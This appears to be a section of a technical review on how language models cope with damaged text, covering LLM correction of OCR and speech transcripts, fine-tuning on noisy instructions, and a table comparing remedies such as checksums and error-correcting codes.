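One repair pass removed most of the harm from character edits but only a quarter of the harm from replaced words, probably because a wrong word is harder to detect when it is spelt correctly. Repeating it added little. Fine-tuning on 2,900 pairs of damaged and clean texts helped more with replaced words, but some of those pairs came from the same collection as the test instructions, which may have given the model an advantage. Making the text more predictable did harm, which shows that a more natural sentence isn't necessarily closer to the original.

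### When correction damages names and numbers

Tests on scanned and spoken text show that correction programs can introduce errors when the text has unusual but correct details. In *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026), adding a language model made every text-scanning system less accurate overall. The models sometimes changed text that was already right or added explanations. The scores count every departure from the original, so some of the changes may have been harmless, but a historian who needs the exact text would still be worse off.

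*The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) reports more mixed results from using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 Google model, to correct speech-recognition transcripts of medical conversations. The model removed 54 wrongly inserted terms for how a patient takes a drug and 42 for medical problems. But the corrected transcripts had 12 more wrongly inserted medication terms and were missing four more body measurements. The average error rate could therefore fall even as errors increase in the details that matter most to a patient.

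Correction can also damage the depot names, customer names and product codes in a warehouse's messages. A spell-checker might change the surname "Smyth" to "Smith", and a language model might replace an unusual quantity with a common one. The safest policy is to keep the original text next to the corrected version, check names and codes against the warehouse's own records, and ask the customer before changing any number. *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) proposes a similarly cautious system for speech transcripts, which looks for errors before correcting anything and verifies the answer afterwards. The paper reports that this reduces invented content.

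### Training on damaged text

Developers can also train a model to handle damaged prompts directly, which avoids a separate correction step for each prompt. Ordinary instruction tuning doesn't seem to provide this tolerance. Zhao and colleagues found that it raised scores but did not make models more robust to typos.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 on damaged instructions. They started with about 123,000 instructions and their answers, and varied the share of instructions they damaged from none to all. They used six kinds of damage, including misspelling, deleting or replacing a quarter of the words.

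Training on damaged instructions brought small gains. With every test instruction damaged, Qwen2.5 7B scored 68.9% on the MMLU exam after clean training and 69.2% after fully noisy training, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.7% and 61.2%. Qwen gained more on a set of difficult reasoning tasks, scoring 50.6% after clean training and 54.8% when half of its training instructions were damaged. But it had scored 54.9% before any of this training, so the noise only prevented a loss that clean training had caused. The maths scores are hard to interpret, because Qwen did far better with all the test instructions damaged (about 45%) than with a quarter damaged (about 13%).

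Training on damaged instructions could also encourage a model to guess what is missing without saying so. Suppose the instruction "Translate the sentence into French" loses the word "French", but the correct answer in the training data is still the French translation. The model is then rewarded for guessing the language. A developer could avoid this by changing the correct answer to a clarifying question whenever the damage removes something essential. Alajrami and colleagues measured accuracy on standard tests, which can't show whether a model has become more likely to guess.

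### Comparing the remedies

A system can use several of these remedies as long as it verifies the checksum before cleaning the text. If the check fails and the original is still available, the system should fetch it again instead of using a model to guess its contents.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it restores | Can it invent content? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum and resending | An intact original and a way to request it | The exact text | No |
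| Error-correcting code | Spare bits | The exact text, if there are few enough errors | Rarely, and the result is usually gibberish |
| CL-SEC | Word lengths, bit probabilities and a vocabulary | Exact words in most cases, with guessed punctuation | Yes, though the signal limits it |
| Segment repair | A trained model and the received signal | Exact words, if they are among the candidates | Yes, though comparison with the signal catches many errors |
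| LLM-assisted LDPC decoding | Parity checks and a language model | Exact bits in many cases | Yes, but the checks reject most wrong proposals |
| Interleaving | Several packets and some delay | Nothing by itself, but it makes gaps smaller | No, but a model filling the gaps can |
| Parity packet | One extra packet per group | One lost packet, exactly | No |
| Token encoding | A trained model at the sender | The main meaning | Yes, because a model rewrites the text |
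| Spell-checker | A dictionary | A likely spelling | Yes, by choosing the wrong word |
| Self-denoising or correction prompts | At least one extra model call | A likely wording | Yes |
| Training on damaged text | Fine-tuning | Nothing, since the model works from the damaged prompt | Yes, and it may do so silently |
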